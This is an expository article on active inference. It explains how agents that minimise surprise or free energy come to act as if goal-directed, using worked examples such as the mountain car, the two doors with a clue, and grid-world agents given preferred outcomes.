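# Goal-directed behaviour in agents that minimise surprise

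## What is a surprise-minimising agent, and what counts as a goal?

A surprise-minimising agent is a system that learns and acts to keep its observations close to what its own model of the world predicts. It may be an animal, a simulated car or a program moving through a maze. The idea comes mainly from theoretical neuroscience, where Karl Friston of University College London developed its best-known form, active inference. The main rival view is that agents act to collect as much reward as they can. The definition of a surprise-minimising agent includes no goal or task, but the agent can still behave as though it had one, depending on what its model predicts and how the model came to predict it.

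### Surprise and the generative model

In this literature surprise is a number. If an agent's model gives an observation o the probability p(o), then

surprise = −ln p(o)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. An event to which the model gives probability 0.9 costs 0.11 nats when it happens. One with probability 0.1 costs 2.30 nats, a certain event costs nothing, and the cost rises without limit as the probability approaches zero. McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015), in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, warn against confusing this quantity with the feeling of being surprised. The two come apart easily: any particular order of a well-shuffled pack of cards has a surprise of about 156 nats, and nobody gasps at it.

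Surprise also depends on which agent's model is used to calculate it. Being out of water is very improbable for a fish but normal for a person.

The agent's model is a generative model, which jointly assigns probabilities to hidden states of the world and the observations they produce. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, illustrate it with a farmer who can see crop yields but not soil quality. The farmer's model covers how likely each soil quality is, how fertiliser changes it, and what yields each kind of soil tends to give. The model is called generative because it can simulate harvests. After an actual harvest, the farmer can use the model and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each kind of soil.

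To find the surprise of a harvest, the farmer must add up its probability over every possible state of the soil. This is easy with two kinds of soil. But a pattern of light on a retina has too many possible causes to sum over, so an agent that is supposed to minimise surprise cannot compute it.

### Free energy

Free energy is the way round this. Write q(s) for the agent's current beliefs about the hidden state s, and p(s, o) for the probability that the generative model gives to that state and the observation together. Then

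F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(s, o) ]

This uses only the agent's beliefs and model. It also equals surprise plus the divergence between q(s) and the exact Bayesian beliefs. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions match. Free energy is therefore never less than surprise, and equals it when the agent's beliefs are exactly the Bayesian ones.

Another rearrangement gives F = complexity − accuracy. Complexity is the divergence between the agent's beliefs after the observation and its beliefs before it, so this term penalises changes in belief. Accuracy is the average log probability of the observation under the new beliefs.

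Take a door that is open or closed, with probability 0.5 each. If it is open, the agent feels a draught with probability 0.8, and if it is closed, with probability 0.2. The agent feels a draught. The overall probability of that was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprise is 0.69 nats whatever the agent goes on to believe. The free energy does depend on the beliefs:

| Belief after the draught (open / closed) | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
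|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.19 | −0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.69 | −0.22 | 0.92 |

An agent that ignores the draught has a free energy of 0.92. Updating its beliefs to 0.8/0.2, the answer Bayes' rule gives, lowers free energy to the level of surprise. An agent that becomes certain explains the draught even better, but the increase in complexity brings its free energy back to 0.92, the same as if it had learned nothing.

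The name "free energy" comes from physics because the formula has the same shape, an energy term minus an entropy term, but it is not the thermodynamic quantity. Gottwald and Braun trace its use in models of perception to the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel described in 1995. Machine learning researchers have used the same mathematics ever since as a standard way to approximate Bayesian inference, with no agent or action involved.

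### Changing beliefs and changing the world

An agent can lower its surprise at future draughts by revising its beliefs, though this doesn't change how surprising the draught it already felt was. Once its beliefs are 0.8/0.2, the agent assigns a second draught a probability of 0.68, which corresponds to a surprise of only 0.39 nats.

The agent can also shut the door, but whether this reduces its surprise depends on its model. The agent above initially gave a draught and still air equal probability, so each had a surprise of 0.69 nats. Measured by those initial probabilities, shutting the door gains nothing, and the agent is indifferent to draughts. Suppose another agent's model assigns a fixed probability of 0.95 to the door being closed. For this agent, a draught has a surprise of 1.47 nats and still air 0.26. Its surprise averages 1.23 nats with the door open and 0.50 with it shut. An observer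 would say that this agent wants the door shut, although its model contains only a high probability that the door is closed.

The same agent could also lower its surprise by giving up its fixed expectation and accepting that the door is open. It would then predict draughts, and its surprise would again average 0.50 nats. Minimising surprise therefore does not by itself determine whether the agent shuts the door or gets used to the cold. For it to shut the door, something has to keep its expectation fixed.

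McGregor and colleagues point out that "prediction" suggests a belief the agent will drop if it proves wrong, and "intention" suggests something the agent will act on, yet active inference treats the two alike. If the agent's arm does not move left as expected, the agent may push harder, conclude that something is holding the arm, or do some of each.

For quantities that vary smoothly, such as temperature or the position of a limb, theorists usually work with prediction error, the difference between the sensed value and the predicted one. *What is mood?* notes that under simplifying assumptions surprise reduces to prediction error weighted by precision, which is the inverse of the variance the model allows. With bell-shaped noise, the part of surprise that depends on the error is the squared error divided by twice the variance. If the model predicts 20 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C,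 a reading of 17 °C adds 4.5 nats of surprise. With a standard deviation of 3 °C, it adds only half a nat. An agent can shrink the error through perception, which moves the prediction towards the reading, or through action, which moves the reading towards the prediction, for instance by turning on a heater. Which it does depends largely on precision. An agent that holds its prior expectation with high precision tends to act, while one that puts more trust in its senses tends to revise its prediction.

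### Friston's papers of 2009 and 2010

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, set out to show that an agent could learn a standard control task without any notion of reward. They started from the idea that an animal survives only as long as it stays within a limited range of states, so it must keep its average surprise low over time.

Friston and colleagues used the mountain car task, in which a car has to park near the top of a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. They wrote down a "desired density", a probability distribution concentrated on the parking place, and used a standard optimisation routine to design a training environment whose forces would carry a car there. The agent spent 16 trials in this environment with its own action switched off, while random pushes displaced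 the car and the forces brought it back. It learned the equations of motion and so came to expect to end up on the hill.

The experimenters then put the agent in the normal landscape, without the helpful forces, and switched action on. The car did not move as the model predicted, so the agent acted to cancel the discrepancy. The car backed away from the goal, gathered speed, climbed, and held itself in place with a small steady force. A simulated wind hardly affected it. When the experimenters lowered the precision of the learned expectations step by step, the car first rocked more than it needed to, then wavered at the bottom of the valley, and finally stopped resisting gravity.

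This proof of concept gave the agent a good deal of help. The agent started with the correct form of the equations and had to learn only their parameters. The hard part of the problem, finding a route that begins by going the wrong way, was already solved in the design of the training environment. The setup includes no reward, but the desired density serves much of the same purpose.

In 2010 Friston proposed that perception, action and learning in the brain all minimise free energy, and he treated innate values as prior expectations shaped by natural selection. In later models, the agent chooses between whole courses of action using a forward-looking score called expected free energy. The theory now also includes the claim that any system that persists can be described as minimising free energy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues,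 2022) derives this claim from the physics of random systems.

### Reward and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward after each action and learns a policy, here a rule from states to actions, that maximises the expected sum of future rewards. Many methods estimate the value of each state, meaning the reward the agent can expect from there onwards. They improve this estimate using a reward prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the estimate implied. This differs from the sensory prediction error of the previous pages because an unexpectedly large reward is good for a reward maximiser, whereas a surprise minimiser treats a deviation in either direction as bad. For the mountain car, a designer using reinforcement learning might give the agent one point for reaching the parking place and let it discover by trial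 and error that it should reverse first.

### Four tests of goal-directedness

Calling an agent goal-directed need not imply that it has conscious intentions. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) argues that goal-directedness involves no mysterious force and can be defined by what a system does. Four behavioural tests recur across philosophy, biology and animal psychology, and they also suit simulated agents. The agent should reach the same end from different starting points, recover from disturbance, take another route when the usual one is blocked, and change its behaviour when the outcome loses its value.

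Testing from different starting points matters because a fixed sequence of movements can look purposeful from a single one. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes rats running a plus-shaped maze, where some learn which way to turn and others learn which place to go to. A rat that learned to turn left ends up in the wrong arm when it starts from the opposite side of the maze.

The other usual test of goal-directedness is whether a system recovers from disturbance. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives the example of water in mammalian blood, which the kidneys and muscles together hold at about 90 per cent. After the animal drinks or sweats, both change their rates until the water returns to that level. But Bedau points out that a marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns to it after a push. Philosophers have tried to exclude the marble by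 requiring more complicated mechanisms, such as two independent restoring forces. Bedau's counterexample is a steel pendulum hung above a magnet, which has two such forces but is no more goal-directed than it would be without the magnet.

Heylighen's solution is to count only systems far from equilibrium, roughly those that must keep using energy to stay as they are. This excludes the marble, but *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) objects that it also excludes the self-moving patterns in Lenia, a simulated world with no explicit energy variable, even though those patterns satisfy many of the classic criteria.

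A simpler test for the marble is to block its route. It comes to rest against a small barrier, because going round would mean moving away from the bottom for a while. The mountain car does move away from its goal first. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, follow William James in treating the capacity to reach a goal by different means as the mark of intelligence, which they think comes in degrees. The test also works on less obvious subjects, such as gene regulation. *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* reports simulations of 432 systems drawn from models of gene regulation. The researchers added noise, gave sudden pushes and put up walls in the space of possible gene activity, then compared where each system ended up with where it had been heading. Noise easily threw some systems off, and walls barely affected at least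 one.

The remaining test comes from the study of habit. *Investigating habits* recounts an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for food, then came to associate the food with a drug that made them ill. When they were tested at the lever without food, those that had trained only briefly pressed less. If the lever had still delivered food, the animals could have learned from tasting it again, but without food they could only use what they already knew about the result of pressing. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a gentler version, in which mice ate their fill for 45 minutes before the test. Briefly trained mice pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been working for than after filling up on a different one. A habit, by contrast, continues regardless of the outcome's current value to the animal.

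Persistence alone cannot make this distinction. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured persistence by having a language model build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed partway through, to see whether it would start again. Another task counted how many times the model repeated a measurement. The researchers found this count unreliable because a language model can get stuck producing the same output over and over, and those repetitions also count as persistence.

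Devaluation is also difficult to test in a surprise minimiser. An experimenter can change how much a mouse values a food without changing its knowledge of how to get it. The 2009 mountain car doesn't allow this, because the same learned equations of motion contain both the agent's expectation of ending on the hill and its expectation of how it will travel there. Friston and colleagues propose changing such an agent's behaviour by exposing it to a new environment, but that is retraining, which would alter a habit too. A fair devaluation test needs an agent that stores its preferred outcomes apart from its knowledge of how the world works. An experimenter could then lower the probability attached to the old goal and see whether the agent still takes the old route.

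Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, a worry that applies to all tests of this sort. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every path is then equally good, and searching looks the same as wandering. They also ask how anyone could tell a mouse that wants this piece of cheese from one that wants any cheese, or one that just wants to stop being hungry. An experimenter can accept much of this and still use the tests by naming the outcome in advance and checking that the agent can affect it. A pass is then evidence about that outcome in that setting, though a finer description of the goal might fit equally well.

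### Where a goal could come from

A designer can build in a goal by giving an outcome a high probability in the agent's model, so that the agent treats the outcome's absence as an error to correct. Evolution may do the same for animals. According to *Flexible intentions*, an organism's phenotype determines which states are unsurprising under its model, such as a body temperature within the survivable range, and the organism then acts to bring about those states.

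Some theorists would not group designers and evolution together like this. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts a machine, whose goal an outsider specifies in advance, with a living organisation, which generates its own most basic goal because it must keep itself in existence. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, likewise ground biological norms in present self-maintenance instead of past selection. The disagreement hardly affects simulations in which a programmer specified the preference, but it matters more for living tissue.

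An agent might instead learn its goal from experience. If its model learns which sensations have been frequent, the agent comes to expect them and tends to act to restore them. Two otherwise identical agents with different histories should then pursue different goals when placed in the same world, which an experimenter can check.

The environment is the third candidate. In some surroundings only a few ways of behaving keep the input predictable, and an agent with no preference among outcomes may still settle into one of these behaviours. If the agent is moved to different surroundings, it should no longer appear to pursue the same goal, much as the marble's "goal" comes from the bowl.

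Real cases can mix all three. The mountain car expected to reach the hilltop because it had learned in an environment that carried it there, and the modellers had built that environment around a destination they had chosen.

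## How does minimising surprise lead to a choice of action?

The mountain car reached its hilltop by cancelling prediction errors as they arose, without comparing plans. This mechanism works like a reflex, and active inference still uses it to control limbs and other things that move smoothly. In the 2010s, theorists added a second mechanism, in which the agent scores several courses of action before picking one.

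### Action as a fulfilled prediction

Suppose an agent's elbow is bent at 60°, but its model expects 90°. Three angles matter: the one the agent feels, the one it believes the elbow is at, and the one its model expected beforehand. With bell-shaped noise, and leaving out constants, the free energy is

F = (felt − believed)² / 2σ₁² + (believed − expected)² / 2σ₂²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations that the model allows for the two errors. Let both be 10°. An agent that trusts its senses completely and believes 60° has a free energy of 4.5 nats, all from the second term. One that ignores its senses and believes 90° also has 4.5, all from the first. The best compromise is to believe 75°, which halves the free energy to 2.25. No further change of belief can lower it.

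Action can lower the free energy by changing the felt angle. The muscles pull in whichever direction shrinks the first term, so the elbow bends towards 75°. As the felt angle rises, the believed angle rises too, since the best compromise always lies between the felt angle and the expected one. The process stops only when all three angles are 90° and the free energy is zero.

In Friston's account, the brain sends the spinal cord a prediction of what the sensors in the muscles and joints should report, and reflexes contract the muscles until the reports match the prediction. A prediction of the arm's position therefore replaces a command to move, and the brain need not calculate the force in each muscle. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) point out in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the agent does need some model of how its actions alter its sensations. In a simple reflex, the body's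 wiring can supply this model, because a stretched muscle contracts and so shortens again.

If somebody holds the elbow at 60°, the agent keeps pushing for as long as it expects the angle to be 75°. But the reflex responds only to a current error. The mountain car could not work out whether another route would be better, or look at a map first. To do either, an agent has to compare possible futures.

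### Scoring courses of action in advance

*Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes the second mechanism, which applies to worlds with a limited number of states and separate time steps. The agent makes an observation and updates its beliefs about the hidden state by minimising free energy, as before. For each policy (here, a fixed sequence of actions), it then predicts which states and outcomes would follow. It gives every policy a score, the expected free energy G, and converts the scores into probabilities. For each possible next action, it adds up the probabilities of the policies that prescribe it. It takes the action with the highest total, observes the result, and begins again. The two mechanisms can also work together. Da Costa and colleagues cite models in which a decision made this way sets the predictions that a movement then fulfils.

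The score of a policy π is

G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − information gain

E is the average over the outcomes o that the agent predicts under the policy, and C is the preference distribution. Information gain is the expected divergence between the agent's beliefs about the hidden state after the outcome and its beliefs before it. Lower scores are better, so the agent favours policies that it expects to bring preferred outcomes or to give it information about the hidden state.

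The first term is an average surprise, measured relative to C. An agent in an empty room may predict with certainty that it will find no food there, so finding none is no surprise under that prediction. But if C gives food a probability of 0.9, the surprise relative to C is 2.30 nats. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues warn against confusing C with the probability that the agent's generative model gives to an observation, as some earlier papers did. They use one distribution to predict what the agent will observe and another to specify what it should aim to observe. The agent needs both because it could hardly plan well if its only model of the world were biased towards what it preferred.

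The other common form of the score is

G(π) = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and the preference distribution. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in a dark room, which makes observations less ambiguous.

The two forms are always equal. The entropy H of the predicted outcomes measures how spread out they are. The average surprise under C equals risk plus H, and the information gain equals H minus ambiguity. Subtracting the information gain from the average surprise cancels H and leaves risk plus ambiguity.

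Finally, a function called the softmax turns scores into probabilities:

P(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G)

where the sum runs over all the policies. A policy whose score is lower by 0.69 nats is twice as probable.

### Two doors and a clue

Suppose food is behind one of two doors, each equally likely, and C gives food 0.9 and no food 0.1. The agent can open the left door, look at a clue that reveals where the food is, or wait. (The right door would score the same as the left, so one door is enough for the example.)

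| Action | Average surprise under C | Information gain | G | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 2/3 |
| Look at the clue | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2/9 |
| Wait | 2.30 | 0.00 | 2.30 | 1/9 |

Opening the door brings food half the time, so its average surprise is halfway between 0.11 for food and 2.30 for no food. The agent also learns where the food is, because if the left side is empty, the food is on the right. Reading the clue gives the same information but no food, and waiting gives neither. The example assumes that C assigns the same probability to every reading of the clue, so the readings add the same constant to every score and can be ignored.

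When the score is written as risk plus ambiguity, opening the door has a risk of 0.51 and no ambiguity. An unreliable clue adds ambiguity. If the clue is right only 80 per cent of the time, it yields 0.19 nats of information instead of 0.69, so the score for checking it rises to 2.11. That is the sum of a risk of 1.61, which is unchanged, and an ambiguity of 0.50.

The balance between food and information depends on how strong the preference is. If C gives food only 0.6, the probabilities become 45 per cent for opening, 37 for looking and 18 for waiting. Modellers can also multiply every G by a precision parameter before the softmax. A precision of 2, which doubles the scores in the table, raises the probability of opening the door to 88 per cent. Da Costa and colleagues link this parameter to dopamine and to an animal's confidence in its plans. They also have the agent take the most probable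 action, so it would open the door every time, whereas an agent that sampled its action from the original probabilities would open it two times in three.

This kind of agent can take the devaluation test that the mountain car could not, because it stores C apart from its knowledge of doors and clues. If an experimenter swaps the two preferences, so that food has 0.1 and no food has 0.9, the probability of opening the door falls from 67 to 18 per cent without any retraining. The agent now looks at the clue 55 per cent of the time, since the information is still worth having and looking no longer means going without something it prefers.

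### Uncertainty about the model itself

So far the agent has known how its world works and been unsure only about where the food was. If it is also unsure about the parameters of its model, such as how often a lever pays out, the score gains another term:

G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − information gain about states − information gain about parameters

Da Costa and colleagues call the two kinds of information salience and novelty. Novelty corresponds to the agent's curiosity about what would happen if it did something. Novelty is also subtracted in the risk and ambiguity form.

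Suppose an agent can pull a lever that pays out with an unknown probability, and it considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first pull is expected to provide 0.19 nats of information about that probability. After 18 pulls, nine of which paid out, another pull is expected to provide only 0.02. As the agent becomes more certain of the probability, it has less reason to pull the lever for information, and preferred outcomes count for more in its choices.

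### Planning further ahead

The agent at the doors looked only one step ahead, so it could gain only information from the clue. For longer plans, the agent adds up the scores of the steps, as *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes.

Suppose the agent may open only one door and must then stay with whatever it finds. Over two steps, opening the left door at once and looking at the clue first both score 1.71. Each further step adds 1.20 to the score for opening at once, because half the time the agent is stuck without food, but only 0.11 to the score for looking first. Over three steps the scores are 2.92 and 1.82, and the softmax makes looking first three times as likely as opening at once. If the agent could try the other door after a wrong guess, opening at once would remain the better plan, since the first door is as informative as the clue.

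This calculation lets the second action depend on what the clue shows. A fixed sequence cannot do that, so "look, then open the left door" finds food only half the time, however good the clue is. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, tested how much this limitation matters. They first used a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of two arms and a cue off to the side that revealed which. Every planner with an information term visited the cue in all 200 trials and always found the reward. This included the planner that scored fixed sequences, which succeeded because it planned again after every step. Two planners without an information term never visited the cue and chose the correct arm about half the time.

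In a second, harder maze, the correct goal gave a reward of 1, the wrong one a penalty of 1, and a safe option a reward of 0.33. After visiting the cue, the agent landed in a random location, so the right next move depended on where it was. The planner that scored fixed sequences visited the cue in only 66 per cent of trials and reached the correct goal in 61 per cent. An existing method called sophisticated inference, in which the agent works out how its beliefs will change at each future step, visited the cue every time and reached the goal in 94 per cent. Nuijten and colleagues' planner, which learns a rule from states to actions, reached the goal in all 200 trials. They argue that a planner restricted to fixed sequences undervalues observations because it cannot take into account that its later actions will depend on them.

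The information term does not always help. In a larger grid, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door while seeing only the squares around it. Planners with and without the term each succeeded in 89 of 100 trials, because the agent came across the key and the door as it moved about.

Looking further ahead also takes more computation. With four possible actions, there are 256 sequences of four steps and more than a million of ten. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that the agent stop evaluating a policy as soon as its score falls far behind the best one, as people seem to do when a line of thought leads to a large loss. They concede that this pruning is not enough for very long plans, for which they propose models with several levels, where slow decisions at the top set the context for quick ones below.

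### Does the score follow from minimising surprise?

The information term made the agents in the mazes visit the cue, so it matters whether the term comes from minimising surprise. Millidge and colleagues reconstruct the usual argument that it does. In the theory, an agent minimises free energy in everything it does, including choosing a policy, so it must expect to choose policies that will keep its free energy low. Since it does not know its future observations, it has to average free energy over the ones it predicts. The result is supposed to be G, including the information term.

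Millidge and colleagues object to the last step. They kept the ordinary formula for free energy and changed only what they had to, averaging over observations that the agent has not yet made. They call the result the free energy of the future:

Free energy of the future = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o, s)]

Expected free energy = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

Here p̃ is a generative model biased towards preferred outcomes. Like ordinary free energy, the first line uses q(s|o), the agent's belief about the state after it sees the outcome. The second line uses q(s|π), the agent's belief beforehand. The two lines differ by exactly the information gain, so G is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. On this analysis, the drive to explore comes from how theorists defined G.

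At the two doors, the free energy of the future is 1.20 for opening, 2.30 for looking and 2.30 for waiting, so the agent no longer has any reason to prefer looking to waiting. It may even avoid the clue. If p̃ contains the agent's own forecast of the clue's reading, the reading is a coin toss that adds 0.69 nats of surprise and raises the value for looking to 3.00. An observation is informative only if the agent could not already predict it, so an agent that only minimises its expected surprise one step ahead has a reason to avoid information.

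Millidge and colleagues also compare G and the free energy of the future as bounds on the average surprise under C. The free energy of the future is never less than this average, just as ordinary free energy is never less than surprise. But when the agent's beliefs are accurate, G is less than the average by exactly the information gain. For opening the door, G is 0.51 and the average surprise is 1.20. An agent can therefore lower G by seeking information even when its expected surprise stays the same or rises.

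One reply is that exploration reduces surprise in the long run. As the agent learns, it has less left to find out, so the information gain shrinks and G approaches the average surprise. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical argument, but note that other researchers justify hand-added curiosity bonuses in the same way. The door example partly supports the reply. If the agent adds up only its average surprise over three steps, without the information term, the total is 2.51 for looking first and 3.61 for opening a door at once. Curiosity can therefore follow from minimising surprise, provided that the agent plans far enough ahead and foresees how it will use what it learns. But the clue is then valuable only because it leads to food. The separate information term in G is better seen as a shortcut for agents that do not plan that far ahead. Millidge and colleagues suspected that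 a principled account of exploration would need linked time steps, and they left open whether the original theory in continuous time could provide one.

They also proposed replacing G with the divergence between the whole future that the agent predicts and the whole future that it prefers. This keeps the information term and turns into ordinary free energy once the agent has made its observation. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, later generalised the distinction to one between objectives based on evidence, which only raise the probability of preferred outcomes, and objectives based on divergence. However, the replacement equals G minus ambiguity, so it rewards unpredictable outcomes even when the agent learns nothing from them. A screen that showed "left" or "right" at random would score 1.61, the same as the real clue,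 whereas under G it would score 2.30, the same as waiting.

### Later attempts at a derivation

Champion and colleagues report that researchers in the field, including Friston, now accept that free energy and expected free energy (G) are very different quantities. It may still be possible to derive G from something else.

Parr and Friston (2018), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, had already compared G with a second quantity that treats future observations as unknowns. The agent holds beliefs about these observations, as it does about states and policies. Champion and colleagues find a difficulty in the version published in 2019. The derivation uses the same beliefs about states, given an observation, whether or not the model includes the agent's preferences. If the link from states to observations is also the same in both cases, the agent's prior belief about which state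 it is in must equal its preference about which state to be in, so a hungry agent that prefers to be fed would have to start out believing that it was fed.

Another route starts from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred distribution of states, given enough time. Da Costa and colleagues take this route, and so does a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston. Champion and colleagues examined the textbook's version and compared four formulas that all go by the name of expected free energy. They relate as follows:

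risk over outcomes + ambiguity = −E[ln C(o)] − information gain ≤ risk over states + ambiguity = expected energy − entropy

Risk over states compares the hidden states that the agent predicts with those it prefers. Expected energy is the average of −ln p̃(o, s), and the entropy is that of the predicted states. The assumption about reaching preferred states justifies the two formulas on the right. It does not justify the two on the left, which the example of the doors uses, because they give a smaller quantity, and a reason for minimising the larger one does not extend to it. One can derive all four formulas by starting from the left, but Champion and colleagues know of no rigorous justification for starting there.

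The chain also requires preferences over outcomes to be compatible with preferences over states, and often they are not. Suppose there are two states and a sensor that reports the correct one 60 per cent of the time. An agent might prefer to get the reading for the first state with probability 0.8, but even if it were always in that state, it would get that reading only 60 per cent of the time. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. A program can still work by using only one kind of preference, so two programs that both minimise "expected free energy" may be minimising different things.

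*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, which gives the derivation from the physics of random systems, avoids the problem by considering systems with almost no random fluctuations. In such systems, states and observations correspond one to one, and all four formulas coincide. Ambiguity is then practically zero, but Friston and his co-authors keep the term for it in applications so that their agents will seek out unambiguous situations. The derivation therefore works best when the agent can already see what state it is in and so has least need to look for clues.

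*Active inference and artificial reasoning* defends G on other grounds, as a combination of Bayesian decision theory, which chooses actions for their expected results, and the theory of optimal experiments, which chooses observations for their expected information. Both theories have a long history in statistics, and together they make G a sensible quantity to minimise. But G enters the agent's model as a prior over courses of action, and an agent without that prior could still minimise its surprise.

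Nuijten and colleagues tried to make planning part of ordinary free energy minimisation. They build on planning as inference, an older idea in which the agent supposes that it has reached its goal and infers what it probably did to get there. Taken naively, this makes the agent too optimistic. Someone who supposes that they have won the lottery, for example, will infer that they bought a ticket. An existing correction stops the agent from treating luck as something it controls. In the grid with the locked door, a planner with neither the correction nor an information term succeeded in 4 trials out of 100, compared with 89 for the corrected planner. The correction does not produce curiosity, though, and the corrected planner still ignored the cue in both mazes.

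To produce it, Nuijten and colleagues add epistemic priors to the generative model. These priors raise the probability of policies that keep many future states open, of states that give clear observations, and of observations from which the agent can learn about its parameters. The researchers prove that the ordinary free energy of this enlarged model equals the average G of the agent's policies, plus a complexity term and a constant. Minimising this free energy gives the agent a softmax over policies, with the complexity of each policy added to its score. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), an earlier version of the work, concluded that this made planning consistent with the free energy principle again.

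The proof unites perception and planning in a single calculation, but Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the priors so that G would appear. The priors also depend on the beliefs that the agent is trying to work out, so it has to solve for both at once. An agent whose model contains these priors will explore, but minimising surprise does not require them. So, as in Millidge and colleagues' analysis, the designer, or perhaps evolution, has to add the drive to explore.

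## Do agents given a preferred outcome complete tasks in a fixed environment?

In most simulations of active inference, the designer supplies both the preferred outcome and the drive to explore. The experiments can therefore show whether an agent brings about that outcome, but not how it might develop a goal of its own. Most use a fixed environment, where the rules do not change and little happens unless the agent acts. Examples are a maze and a valley with a car at the bottom.

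### The mountain car and its successors

The first demonstration was the 2009 mountain car, which climbed its hill without any reward after a training environment had taught it to expect to be at the top. Friston and colleagues also helped it by switching off its learning before the test. Otherwise it might have learned that cars in this landscape roll to the bottom, and come to expect that instead.

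Another simulation by Friston and colleagues used the same mechanism without any destination. They gave an agent the equations of the Lorenz attractor, a path that loops around two centres forever without repeating itself. In the agent's actual surroundings, all movement died away towards a single resting point, but the agent still followed the looping path because it acted to cancel its prediction errors. An outside push hardly altered its course. Such an agent carries out whatever its expectations describe, so it heads for a destination only if those expectations include one.

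Later versions of the mountain car did not use the special training environment. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011), the agent found the parking place almost immediately once the researchers supplied a cost function, which marks some states as undesirable. *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing* (2019) used an agent that planned 20 steps ahead. It inferred that it should first move left, away from the goal, and then use full throttle to the right. A car that only accelerated to the right never got past the steepest part of the slope. Although the researchers still chose the destination, the 2019 result is better evidence of goal-directedness than the 2009 result, because the detour came from the agent's planning and not from forces that the experimenters had designed.

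### Four ways of writing down a preference

A designer can write the same goal into a preference distribution in several ways. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared four of them using an agent that starts in the top left corner of a 3×3 grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. The agent always sees which square it is on, but it has to learn what its four actions do. An episode has five time steps, including the start, so the agent makes four moves. Only six of the 256 possible sequences reach the goal, each with two moves down and two to the right, so an agent that picked sequences at random would succeed in about 2 per cent of episodes.

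A sharp preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft preference spreads it out, with more on squares closer to the goal. Torresan and colleagues also varied whether the agent had intermediate goals, which are separate preferences for each time step that together mark out a route. They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

| Preference | Share of agents reaching the goal |
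|---|---|
| Sharp, with intermediate goals | 100% in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to rise, and below 100% in several episodes even after the 17th |
| Soft, no intermediate goals | Later still, with a steep drop near episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes |
| Sharp, no intermediate goals | Similar, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

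Torresan and colleagues also report that the agents without intermediate goals reached the goal 15 per cent of the time with a soft preference and 14.2 per cent with a sharp one. These figures come from a map of how often the agents occupied each square, so they are shares of time steps, not episodes, and cannot be compared directly with the success rates in the table. The goal is four moves from the start, so an agent can be on it in only the last of the five time steps, and the highest possible figure is 20 per cent. The agents must therefore have reached the goal in about 75 per cent of episodes with a soft preference and 71 per cent with a sharp one.

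The best agents achieved a perfect score with preferences that specified the right square for every time step. This makes the score less impressive, because the designers had already solved the task for them, much as the 2009 training environment had provided the solution for the car.

### Why an unfamiliar plan can look better than a good one

The agents without intermediate goals often rated a failing sequence above all six successful ones. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the risk term in expected free energy, which here compares the squares the agent predicts with those it prefers.

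Suppose that a sharp preference gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. The risk at each time step is the divergence of the agent's predicted distribution over squares from this preference. If the agent is certain that it will be on a particular wrong square, the risk is 4.61 nats. If it has no idea where it will be and gives all nine squares the same probability, the risk is only 1.91 nats.

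A successful route passes through three other squares before reaching the goal. When the agent knows the route well, the total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08, or 13.90 nats. A sequence the agent knows nothing about has a total risk of 7.62 nats. As the agent learns the successful routes, they can therefore look worse than a sequence it has hardly tried. With an intermediate goal for every step, the familiar route has a total risk of 0.33 nats, far lower than that of any unfamiliar sequence.

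A second quantity, free energy, lowers the probability of unfamiliar sequences because their predictions are vague. The agents use it to infer which sequence they are following, since they keep no record of their own actions. In the simulations, its effect was too small to make the successful sequences the most probable again.

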